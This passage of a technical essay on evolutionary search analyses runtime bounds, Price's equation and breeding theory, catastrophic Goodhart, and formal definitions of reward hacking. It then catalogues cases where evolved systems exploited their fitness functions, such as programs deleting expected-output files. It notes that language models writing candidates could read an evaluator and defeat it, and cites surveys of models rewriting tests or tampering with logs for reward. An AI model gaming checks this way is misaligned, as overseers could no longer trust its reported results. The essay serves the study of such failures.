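Suppose n = 100, k = 4, and each child is made by flipping 20 random bits of its parent. About one child in 800 flips all four missing bits, along with 16 correct ones. This child is worse than its parent but better than its siblings, so the algorithm selects it. If crossover takes each bit from the child with probability 0.2, about one crossover in 22,000 keeps the four useful changes and undoes the other 16. With 625 children and 625 crossovers per round, the algorithm needs about 84,000 evaluations in expectation, around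 3,000 times fewer than the (1+1) EA.

Eremeev and Topchii start from an earlier bound, which for large n is (n/k)^(k/2) times a factor that can grow exponentially with k, compared with about nᵏ for many mutation-only algorithms. They tighten that factor and allow a wider range of settings. The best settings for Jump are very different from those for easy functions, but the paper reports earlier work showing that drawing the settings at random from a heavy-tailed distribution works well on both.

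Crossover can also combine two parents stuck at different local optima. Suppose each has 96 ones, with its four zeros in different positions from the other's. The parents then disagree at eight positions. If crossover picks each bit from either parent with equal probability, the child gets a one at all eight with probability 1/256. The child must then pass through mutation unchanged, which happens 37% of the time at the standard rate, so about one crossover of this pair in 700 produces the optimum. In a population of ten, a random draw of two parents picks this pair once in 50 draws, so the expected wait is about 35,000 crossovers.

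This only works if the population contains such a pair, and selection tends to fill a population with copies of one string. *Maintaining Diversity Provably Helps in Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (Ren, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changes the rule for ties. When more than two candidates share the worst score, the modified algorithm keeps the two that differ at the most positions and removes one of the others. For gaps of up to n/4, the paper proves an upper bound on running time in which the term for the gap is proportional to 4ᵏ times the square of the population size. The best bound the paper cites for the unmodified algorithm contains (n/k)ᵏ instead. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that the unmodified algorithm is that slow.

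Jump also suits this method unusually well. With n = 100 and k = 4, it has 3.9 million local optima, all equally good and with their errors in different places. The full trap has only one local optimum, so a population that has settled there has no differences for crossover to combine.

### Learning which bits belong together

When a longer problem is made up of many small traps, an algorithm can solve them separately if it can identify which bits form each trap. The 40-bit problem from the previous section has ten four-bit traps. If all ten are stuck at 0000, the (1+1) EA must flip four particular bits at once to fix any one of them, and fixing all ten takes about 19 million evaluations. An algorithm given the groups could try all 16 settings of each trap in turn, which takes at most 160 evaluations.

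Linkage learning, which includes the method that Huynh and colleagues describe, tries to discover the groups from the population. Selection makes bits in the same group agree more often, because 0000 and 1111 both score well. After one round of fitness-proportional selection on a single four-bit trap, any two of its bits agree in 62% of the parents. Independent bits with the same share of zeros would agree in 51%. With a large enough population, the algorithm can detect this difference and then swap whole groups between parents.

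The population must also contain the right setting for each group. In a random population of 100, there is about a 98% chance that 1111 appears in every one of the ten traps. If each trap had 20 bits, a given string would have only about a one in a million chance of containing the right setting for a particular trap. With linkage learning, the amount of search needed depends on the size of the largest deceptive group. This is a great improvement when the groups are small, but it doesn't help if the whole string is one trap.

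Estimation-of-distribution algorithms replace the population with a probability model. The simplest type stores the probability of a one at each position in the string. It samples strings from these probabilities, keeps the best, and sets each probability to the share of kept strings with a one at that position. This model can't represent dependence between bits, so one might expect it to fail on any deceptive function.

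Lehre and Nguyen tested this on Deceptive Leading Blocks, which splits the string into pairs of bits and awards 2 points for each 11, counting from the left until the first pair that is not 11. That pair earns 1 point if it is 00 and nothing if it is 01 or 10, so a search that changes one bit at a time has to lose that point to get from 00 to 11. They proved that, for some settings, the time the simple algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of strings it keeps.

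Doerr and Krejca later traced this failure to samples that were too small. The score depends on the left-hand pairs first, so selection does not yet affect the pairs further right, and in small samples their probabilities drift by chance towards all zeros or all ones. With samples large enough to prevent this, the algorithm needs at most on the order of n² log n evaluations, while the (1+1) EA needs on the order of n³. In a large sample, about a quarter of the strings with 11 in every earlier pair also have 11 in the next one. These score higher than the strings with 00 there, so if the algorithm keeps few enough strings, it selects only those with 11.

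### Proofs about real problems and language models

Most runtime proofs concern functions that researchers invented for the purpose. Huang and colleagues instead proved bounds for three standard problems in combinatorial optimisation, including the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Their bound for that problem covers the case where every city lies on the outer boundary of the set, so the shortest tour follows the boundary. They say the analysis of population-based algorithms on such problems is still at an early stage.

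Evolutionary search is harder to analyse when a language model writes the candidates, but two recent papers give convergence theorems for this case. *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method in which the prompt contains some earlier solutions, their scores and a request for better ones. It proves that if the prompt always lists the best solutions found so far, the probability that it contains an optimal solution approaches 1 as the search continues. If the prompt lists only the most recent solutions, the limit is below 1. The proof resembles Rudolph's, with the contents of the prompt as the state of a Markov chain.

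The negative half of this theorem is narrower than it looks, because the algorithm records its best solution separately, whichever solutions go into the prompt. If every state is reachable when the prompt lists recent solutions, as Lee and colleagues state, Rudolph's argument applies and the record still converges. In either case, the state space is enormous. By Lee and colleagues' formula, ten solutions of five numbers each, with three digits per number, give about 10⁶⁰⁹ possible prompts.

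The positive half depends on the model being able to produce every relevant solution. Models generate text in short units called tokens, and common sampling methods give all but the most likely tokens a probability of exactly zero. Lee and colleagues assume that every token needed to write numbers keeps a nonzero probability. They consider this reasonable because the prompt asks for numbers, but when the model puts most of the probability on one or two digits, the sampling method may exclude the rest.

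Other evidence makes the assumption doubtful in practice. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* analysed 72,000 candidates from searches with 15 language models and found that the models' prior tendencies restrict exploration more than classical mutation does. The more effective models gradually concentrated their search around high-scoring regions. This saves evaluations when the best candidate is nearby, but finding a distant one can take much longer.

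Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *SMCEvolve*, took a different approach to program evolution and proved a bound for a finite number of model calls. Their method aims at a target distribution over programs,

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(βR(x))

where p₀(x) is the probability that the language model writes program x unprompted by earlier results, R(x) is its reward, which plays the part of F, and β sets how much the reward counts. The search starts from programs that the model writes freely and raises the weight on reward in steps until it reaches β. At each step it copies high-reward programs, asks the model to alter them, and accepts or rejects each change at random, with better odds for higher rewards.

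The theorem covers any quantity that takes a value between −1 and 1 for each program. With a probability of at least 3/4, its average over the final population lies within ε of its average under p*. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of model calls needed is at most proportional to

max(1/ε², 1/κ) · βΔ / (1 − ρ)

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and κ is the share of the population that must still carry weight after each increase in pressure. The difficulty of the problem is mostly in ρ, which measures how slowly repeated mutation forgets its starting point. If mutation rarely crosses a gap in the landscape, ρ is close to 1 and the bound becomes enormous.

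The theorem also requires that mutation leave each intermediate distribution unchanged once the search has reached it. An exact version of the accept-or-reject step would achieve this, but it needs probabilities that are not available from commercial language models. Jiang and colleagues used an approximation based on rewards alone, so the theorem does not strictly cover the system they tested. In three runs on a problem of packing circles into a rectangle, that system reached a best score of 0.9993, compared with 0.9514 for the best competing system.

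Even an exact version would not guarantee the best program. Suppose β is 10, the best program has reward 1, and the model writes it once in a billion attempts. If the model writes another program with reward 0.9 once in a thousand attempts, that program gets about 370,000 times as much weight in the target distribution. The two programs would have equal weight only at a β of about 138, and the bound on model calls grows in proportion to β.

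Jiang and colleagues also present their stopping rule as a way to detect convergence, and criticise existing systems for failing to distinguish convergence from a stall. The rule raises the weight on reward as far as it can without letting a few programs dominate. But if every program has the same reward, no increase can make any of them dominate, so the rule goes straight to the final weight and ends the run after one more round of mutation. This happens whether the programs all have the best possible reward or are all stuck at the same local optimum.

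### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1997, shows that any two search algorithms that never evaluate the same candidate twice perform equally well on average over all possible fitness functions on a finite set of candidates.

A case with three candidates that can each score 0 or 1 shows why. There are eight possible functions. If the first candidate scores 1, four functions remain, and each of the other two candidates scores 1 in exactly two of them. The first result doesn't help in choosing between them, so no rule for choosing the next candidate can beat another on average. The same holds for larger sets.

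The theorem does not imply that random search is as good as evolution on any particular problem. On OneMax with 20 bits, the (1+1) EA needs fewer than 200 evaluations, while random sampling needs about a million. The theorem also does not imply that the two are equally good on the problems people actually face. Even with only two possible scores, the number of functions on 20-bit strings has more than 300,000 digits, and almost all of these functions give similar strings unrelated scores. Evaluators for AI systems usually have more structure, since a small change to a network often changes its accuracy only a little.

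The theorem does rule out an algorithm that is better than others on every function. Any advantage on OneMax has to come with a disadvantage on other functions, and the trap is one of those where the (1+1) EA does worse. A designer who claims that a search method will work well therefore has to rely on an assumption about the fitness function.

### A guarantee about F

U does not appear in any of these theorems. Rudolph's optimum is the candidate with the highest F, and the distribution in Jiang and colleagues' theorem depends only on the reward and the language model. When F is misspecified, a stronger guarantee makes it more certain that the search will reach the wrong candidate.

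In the example of six invented prompts for summarising reports, a search that started at candidate 3 and moved only between neighbours got stuck at candidate 1. Suppose the designer instead uses a mutation that produces any of the six candidates with equal probability, and always keeps the candidate with the highest F found so far. This search meets the conditions for convergence. After 25 evaluations, it has a 99% chance of having found candidate 6, which has an F of 90 and a U of 20.

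| Evaluations after the start | Chance of holding candidate 6 | Expected U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45 |
| 1 | 17% | 49 |
| 5 | 60% | 41 |
| 10 | 84% | 29 |
| 25 | 99% | 21 |

Expected U is highest after a single evaluation. Each further evaluation makes the search more likely to succeed as measured by proxy fitness, but lowers the expected U of what it returns.

The target distribution in Jiang and colleagues' method offers some protection, because it gives little weight to a program that exploits a flaw in the reward if the language model would rarely write that program. Raising β weakens this protection, and a designer who wants higher rewards has a reason to do so.

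## How much does true quality improve when selection acts on a proxy?

In the six-prompt example, a search could raise F while lowering U. How much U changes in one generation depends on how strongly U is associated with reproduction across the population. Plant and animal breeders have studied the same problem since the early twentieth century, because they also choose parents by traits they can measure and hope to improve something else.

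### Price's equation

In the 1970s, the geneticist George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average of any property. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from simple bookkeeping. Suppose candidate i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and leaves wᵢ children, where the average number of children is w̄. Its children then make up a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation. If their U differs from their parent's by ΔUᵢ on average, subtracting the old mean from the new one gives

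change in mean U = Cov(w, U)/w̄ + E(wΔU)/w̄

where Cov is the covariance and E the average over the old population. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and it is positive when candidates with higher U leave more children. The other term covers everything that changes between parent and child, which in an evolutionary algorithm is mainly mutation and crossover. F affects the result only through w.

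A population with equal numbers of prompts 1 to 5 has a mean U of 54. If the prompts reproduce in proportion to F, selection raises mean U by 2.0 points, which is the covariance of F and U (113.6) divided by mean F (56.6). If mutation then lowers U by 3 points on average, mean U still falls by 1 point from one generation to the next. When prompt 6 is included in equal numbers, the covariance becomes negative, and selection alone lowers mean U by 1.0 point.

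The equation is exact, but some biologists dismiss it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity but argues that it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes using it this way to measure how much each operator contributes to a search's progress. The equation can't forecast a whole run by itself. As *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains, the covariance changes from one generation to the next, and calculating its new value requires more information about the population than the equation provides.

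### How much gain a correlation gives

Breeders can predict the gain in advance by assuming that average U rises in a straight line with F. The slope of that line is ρσ_U/σ_F, where ρ is the correlation between F and U, and σ_F and σ_U are their standard deviations. If the selected parents score i standard deviations above the mean on F, their U is above the mean by

iρσ_U

on average. Dekkers, in *Basic Principles of Response to Selection*, derives this formula for livestock and calls i the selection intensity. When scores follow a normal distribution, i is 1.75 for the top 10% and 2.42 for the top 2%. For the top 1% it is about 2.67. With ρ = 0.6, selecting the top 1% therefore raises the parents' mean F by 2.67 standard deviations and their mean U by only 1.6.

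The offspring keep only the inherited part of this gain. In animals, some of a parent's advantage comes from its environment or from gene combinations that it does not pass on whole. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selection, gives the standard rule that the offspring's gain equals the parents' advantage multiplied by the heritability. If half the advantage is heritable, a gain of 1.6 becomes 0.8. When a search copies a program or prompt, all of its text is passed on, so the loss comes from changes made to the copy. If mutation lowers U by half a standard deviation on average, the offspring keep 1.1 of the 1.6.

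Selection intensity, i, rises slowly as selection becomes stricter. Keeping the top 0.1% instead of the top 1% means testing ten times as many candidates for the same number of parents, but raises i only from 2.67 to 3.37. This matters when a designer has to choose between accurate tests and cheap ones. Suppose the budget covers ten full evaluations that measure U exactly. The best of the ten candidates has a U about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A proxy with ρ = 0.6 at a tenth of the cost allows 100 candidates, and the top scorer's U is about 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. At a hundredth of the cost, a proxy with the same correlation allows 1,000 candidates, and the figure rises to 1.94.

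Breeders make the same comparison. *Eating Time as a Genetic Indicator of Methane Emissions and Feed Efficiency* predicts how much selecting sheep by eating time would change their methane emissions. It multiplies the gain from direct selection by the genetic correlation between the two traits. *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, a study of wheatgrass, also accounts for the length of the breeding cycle, since an indirect measure can be worth using if it shortens each cycle. For AI designs, the value of a proxy test also depends on its correlation with U, which researchers have to measure for each kind of design.

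### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the proxy score F is true quality U plus independent random measurement error. Among the candidates, U has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3 points, and the error has a standard deviation of 4. The variances of independent quantities add (9 + 16 = 25), so F has a standard deviation of 5. The correlation ρ between F and U is then 3/5, or 0.6.

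The top 1% of candidates have an average score of 73.3, but their average true quality, U, is only 64.8. Selection favours both high U and lucky errors, so errors raise the selected candidates' scores on average, an effect called the winner's curse. If the designer tests them again, the errors are new and the average score falls to about 64.8. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes the same effect in breeding, where the offspring of exceptional parents are generally less exceptional.

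A designer can correct the estimate without a new test by shrinking each score towards the mean. In this example, U accounts for 9/25 of the variance in scores, so a candidate's expected U is 60 plus 0.36 times the difference between its score and the average score. The correction makes the reported result more accurate, but it doesn't change which candidate wins if every score is equally noisy.

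The candidate with the highest score may not have the highest expected U when some candidates have had more tests than others. A candidate that scores 70 in one evaluation has an expected U of 63.6. One that averages 68 over four evaluations has an expected U of 65.5, because the standard deviation of its error is only 2 points. A search that compares raw scores would keep the first candidate, despite its lower expected U. An elitist search that never repeats an evaluation can also keep a candidate with a lucky score for the rest of the run, because later candidates have to beat that inflated score.

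### Why the correlation falls

Selecting on a proxy F weakens its correlation with true quality U among the candidates that remain. When ρ is 0.6 and the scores are normal, keeping the top 1% removes about 90% of the variance in F but only about a third of the variance in U, and the correlation within this group falls to about 0.23. The proxy is as accurate as before, but the remaining candidates all score well on it and differ mostly in ways it doesn't measure.

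Mutation creates new variation, so ρ need not stay this low. But a correlation measured in the first generation may not hold for the new candidates, which may differ from the original ones in other ways. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, the response is fairly predictable for one generation but much less so after several, because selection changes the genetic variances the prediction depends on. In the optimiser search by Chen and colleagues, the relationship between the proxy and true quality eventually reversed.

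### When stronger selection stops helping

According to the formula iρσ_U, stronger selection always helps, though each increase helps less than the last. Whether this is true depends on how often F = U + X contains very large errors X. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, they become rare quickly.

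Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens to U when a selector keeps only candidates with F above a threshold t and keeps raising t. One theorem assumes that X is independent of U and that U has a finite mean. It also requires X to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means roughly that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, the tail of U must be thin enough compared with that of X, so that for some p > 1

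tᵖ · P(U > t) / P(X > t) → 0

as t grows. Under these conditions, the mean U of the selected candidates returns to the average of the whole population, so extreme selection achieves no more than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem for light-tailed error also assumes that the error X and true quality U are independent. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, and U has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the mean U of the selected candidates grows without limit as selection becomes stricter.

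The table compares normal error with heavy-tailed error, which follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In both columns, U is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a variance of 3, so ρ is 0.5.

| Share selected | Gain in U, normal error | Gain in U, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| 0.01% | 1.98 | 0.13 |

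A designer who kept the top 10% would see no sign of a problem. But when the error is heavy-tailed, a very high proxy score (F) is much more likely to come from a very large error than from high true quality (U), so stricter selection mostly finds larger errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction and finds that F and U are negatively correlated among the highest scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than U.

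Independence between U and the error is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which U is standard normal and the error has a variance of 4 when U is between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of U, but nearly all the very high scores come from candidates in the middle band, so the mean U of the selected candidates can't keep rising. This mean tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because candidates near the top of the band need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. The example still shows that light tails are not enough without independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formalisation that does not assume independence.

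Kwa and colleagues also tested reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. One scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for token sequences with high rewards found only small improvements. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but the test covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

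These results do not explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that training too hard against small reward models eventually lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality are not independent, since text that earns an undeserved reward may have features that people dislike. Dependence can also arise when F and U compete for resources. If a prompt can ask for only a limited number of words, each word used to match the benchmark leaves one fewer to serve the reader. U can then fall below its starting level, whereas in the heavy-tailed theorem it only returns to the average.

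Their other theorems show that staying close to a starting model gives only limited protection. Jiang and colleagues' target distribution for program evolution maximises average reward minus a penalty for departing from p₀, the language model's own distribution. If U and the error are independent and light-tailed, and U has no upper limit, mean U grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But if the error is heavy-tailed and U is not, some distributions almost identical to p₀ have arbitrarily high average reward with no improvement in U, because they move a very small amount of probability to outputs with enormous rewards.

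Many fitness functions have a maximum, such as 100% accuracy, so their scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. These functions can still be badly misspecified, and a single rare exploit may ruin a search.

### One exploit in ten thousand

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that scores higher than every honest candidate. The chance that n independent draws include at least one is

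1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If one in 10,000 random candidates exploits the proxy, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 10% in 1,000 draws, 63% in 10,000 and 99% in about 46,000. A designer who checks 1,000 random candidates by hand will probably find nothing wrong, while a search that evaluates 20,000 or 30,000, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, will probably find the exploit.

Once the search has found it, selection spreads it quickly. In a two-way tournament, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and copies the better one. If exploits make up a share p of the population, a tournament produces an honest parent only when both candidates are honest, so the honest share falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)². David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb derived an approximate formula in 1991 for how long the best candidate takes to fill a population of n by tournaments of size s:

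t = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For n = 1,024 and s = 2, this is 12.8, or about 13 generations. Tournaments of four halve the time.

The takeover is hard to notice at first. Suppose honest candidates have an average U of 50 that rises by 1 point per generation, while the exploit has a U of 20.

| Generation | Share of exploits | Mean U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.0 |
| 5 | 3% | 53.9 |
| 8 | 22% | 49.6 |
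| 10 | 63% | 34.7 |
| 13 | 99.97% | 20.0 |

Mean true quality U rises for five generations while the exploit spreads, then collapses. The covariance between fitness w and U changes sign midway through the run, even though the fitness function and selection rule stay the same.

The calculation ignores chance and the possibility that mutation breaks the exploit. If the algorithm picks each tournament's candidates at random, it may never draw the only copy of the exploit. The exploit has about a 14% chance of disappearing this way in the first generation and about a 20% chance of dying out before it spreads. Elitism, the rule that guarantees convergence, removes this risk by ensuring that the search never loses its best exploit.

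### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

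Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting on the proxy also selects for the difference between them. The winner's curse is one example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives another, in which a basketball team drafts players by height alone. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind of Goodhart to deal with, because shrinking the scores toward the mean can correct for it.

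Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches candidates unlike those for which the proxy correlated with true quality. The designer's data contain no such candidates, so shrinking estimates towards the mean does not help. *Embedded Agency* calls this problem harder to anticipate for the same reason.

Causal Goodhart occurs when proxy fitness F is correlated with true quality U, but the features F measures don't cause U. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no more informative. In an evolutionary search, a mutation that adds padding would raise F and leave U unchanged.

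Adversarial Goodhart requires something that deliberately games the measure. Random mutation has no aims, so an exploit it finds belongs to another category of Goodhart effect. A language model that writes the mutations might be different, because it can read a description of the evaluator and write code to defeat it. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial Goodhart because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), has a separate category for models that rewrite tests or tamper with tools and logs to get reward.

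### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could ever make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) if the set contains policies a and b such that

F(a) < F(b) and U(a) > U(b)

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. F and U are unhackable on prompts 1 to 5 because they rank the prompts in the same order. Adding prompt 6 makes them hackable because it has a higher F and a lower U than each of the others.

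Unhackable proxies can be crude. In one example, a person wants a robot to clean three rooms and values each room equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

Their main result is that, if policies can choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For example, suppose policies A, B and C have U values of 10, 5 and 0 and F values of 10, 6 and 0, so both functions prefer A to B and B to C. A policy that follows A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time scores 5.5 on both, so F ranks it below B and U ranks it above. Unless F and U agree on exactly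 how good B is compared with A and C, they will rank some mixture of A and C differently relative to B. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under one of the functions, or nearly deterministic.

The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action, but it doesn't cover finite sets of policies. For any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. The proxy ties some policies that the original reward separates, or separates some that it ties, but doesn't give them all the same value. Many evolutionary searches choose from a finite set of programs or prompts, so the negative result does not rule out a safe proxy for them. But the theorem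 gives no way to find one without knowing U.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One misordered pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the pair differs only slightly in U or the search would almost never encounter it. They suggest that later work could ignore small differences and weight each pair by how likely optimisation is to reach it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different test, defined relative to a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if a policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

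In the prompt example, a high correlation between F and U gives little reassurance. Suppose the base policy picks prompts 1 to 5 equally often and prompt 6 once in 10,000 times. Including prompt 6 lowers the correlation only from 0.947 to 0.945, but a search that maximises F then lowers U from an average of 54 to 20. The definition correctly counts this as hacking. If prompt 6 had a U of 55, it would no longer count, because the result would be slightly better than the base policy's average, even though the search had passed over a prompt with a U of 80.

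## How have evolved systems scored well without doing the task?

Researchers can use a formal definition to classify a proxy only if they already know U. In practice, they have usually found exploits by looking at what evolved. Lehman and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts of such cases from researchers in digital evolution, which covers both evolutionary design and the study of self-copying programs. The accounts predate the use of language models to write candidates, and they differ mainly in which part of the experiment the evolved system exploited.

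### The scoring formula

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

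Falling over scored well because taller creatures landed farther away. If a uniform tower 10 metres tall tips over around its base, its centre lands 5 metres away, which over 10 seconds is an average speed of 0.5 metres per second. A 20-metre tower averages 1 metre per second. Any mutation that adds height therefore raises the score, whereas walking requires joints and a controller that work together. Sims fixed the test by giving each creature time to settle before he began measuring its movement.

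Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that had started lowest, so that a motionless tower would earn nothing.

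Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air as the rest of the body fell. Krcah's repair had removed the reward for standing still but kept the advantage of being tall.

A formula can also leave out something that every expert takes for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that was twice as good as two designs identified in an earlier study as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used a standard geological criterion to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The search found layouts with very high scores, but an expert dismissed them as piles of rock that nobody with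 experience of seismic data would accept.

### The tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, and its fitness function counts the test cases a program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A complete test of sorting would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

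In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores even though they plainly didn't work. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing.

The deletion raised the other candidates' scores as well as that of the program that caused it. When every candidate has the same fitness, the covariance term in Price's equation is zero, so selection can no longer improve U. The empty list, by contrast, left the other programs' scores unchanged, so a program that sorted correctly could still have competed with it.

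A third project limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. In all three cases, the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behaviour, and GenProg eventually produced programs that worked.

### Regularities in the trials

A fitness function can measure the right behaviour and still reward the wrong one if the trials follow a pattern. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that could change their own connections during their lifetimes. They wanted the networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Each network met the objects several times and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that networks couldn't evolve with the answer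 built in.

Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The trials had always alternated between food and poison, so a network could respond correctly by reversing its most recent reward, without any information about the current object. The researchers fixed the experiment by randomizing the order of the objects, which makes this rule no better than chance when food and poison are equally common.

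The random assignment in each generation prevented networks from inheriting the answer, which shows that the team had anticipated one shortcut. But networks could still avoid learning by exploiting the order of the trials.

### The simulator

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the cable that stops an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The software adjusted the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and the score favoured a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. The search produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected it to take many generations.

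The evolved controllers created forces too large for the simulator to store. A number that exceeds its storage can roll over to zero, much as a four-digit counter goes from 9999 to 0000. The simulator therefore recorded the enormous forces as zero and gave the controllers perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues report that this led Feldt to propose evolutionary search as a way to find software bugs. They do not mention a fix to the simulator.

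Many of the other cases in the collection have the same structure, in which the search reaches conditions that the programmers never checked.

| System | Desired behaviour | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Swimming | Rapid twitches that built up calculation errors and gave free energy | A patch to the simulator |
| Cheney's soft robots | Moving across the ground | Bodies of only a few cells, for which the simulator took longer time steps, so that the robots sank into the ground and bounced | More damping, a larger minimum body and shorter time steps |
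| A tic-tac-toe player on an unlimited board | Winning | Moves so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed | None described |
| Robots in the video game NERO | Walking around walls | A wiggle that carried them up the walls | A fix for a bug in the game engine |
| A player of the Atari game Q*bert | A high game score | A sequence of moves that made the first level pay points without end | None described |

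Patching one flaw in a fitness function can leave others. William Punch worked with physicists to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, but the next search found results that broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

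The simulator can itself be a trained network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that extends the earlier collection to all of machine learning, includes an example from 2018. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained networks to imitate the video game Doom, then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a controller that scored well inside the imitation. Their first controllers moved in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed, which the real game doesn't allow. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a controller would fail in the real game because it led the imitation into situations unlike those in its training data.

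### The physical surroundings

Testing candidates on real equipment avoids the errors of a simulator, but anything in the room that affects the equipment can affect fitness. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, with a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Paul Layzell used only ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches to connect them.

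In his first runs, he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. These runs failed because transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random circuits almost never meet. To get the search started, he also rewarded the strength of any output signal, even noise. The fitness function was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f > 60 Hz

a if f ≤ 60 Hz

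where a is the amplitude of the output, f is its frequency and k is a constant. Both a and f are averages over 20 samples taken within 2 milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket is largest when f is on target.

Some circuits had high fitness but did not oscillate stably when Layzell connected them to an oscilloscope. Their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were radio receivers that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

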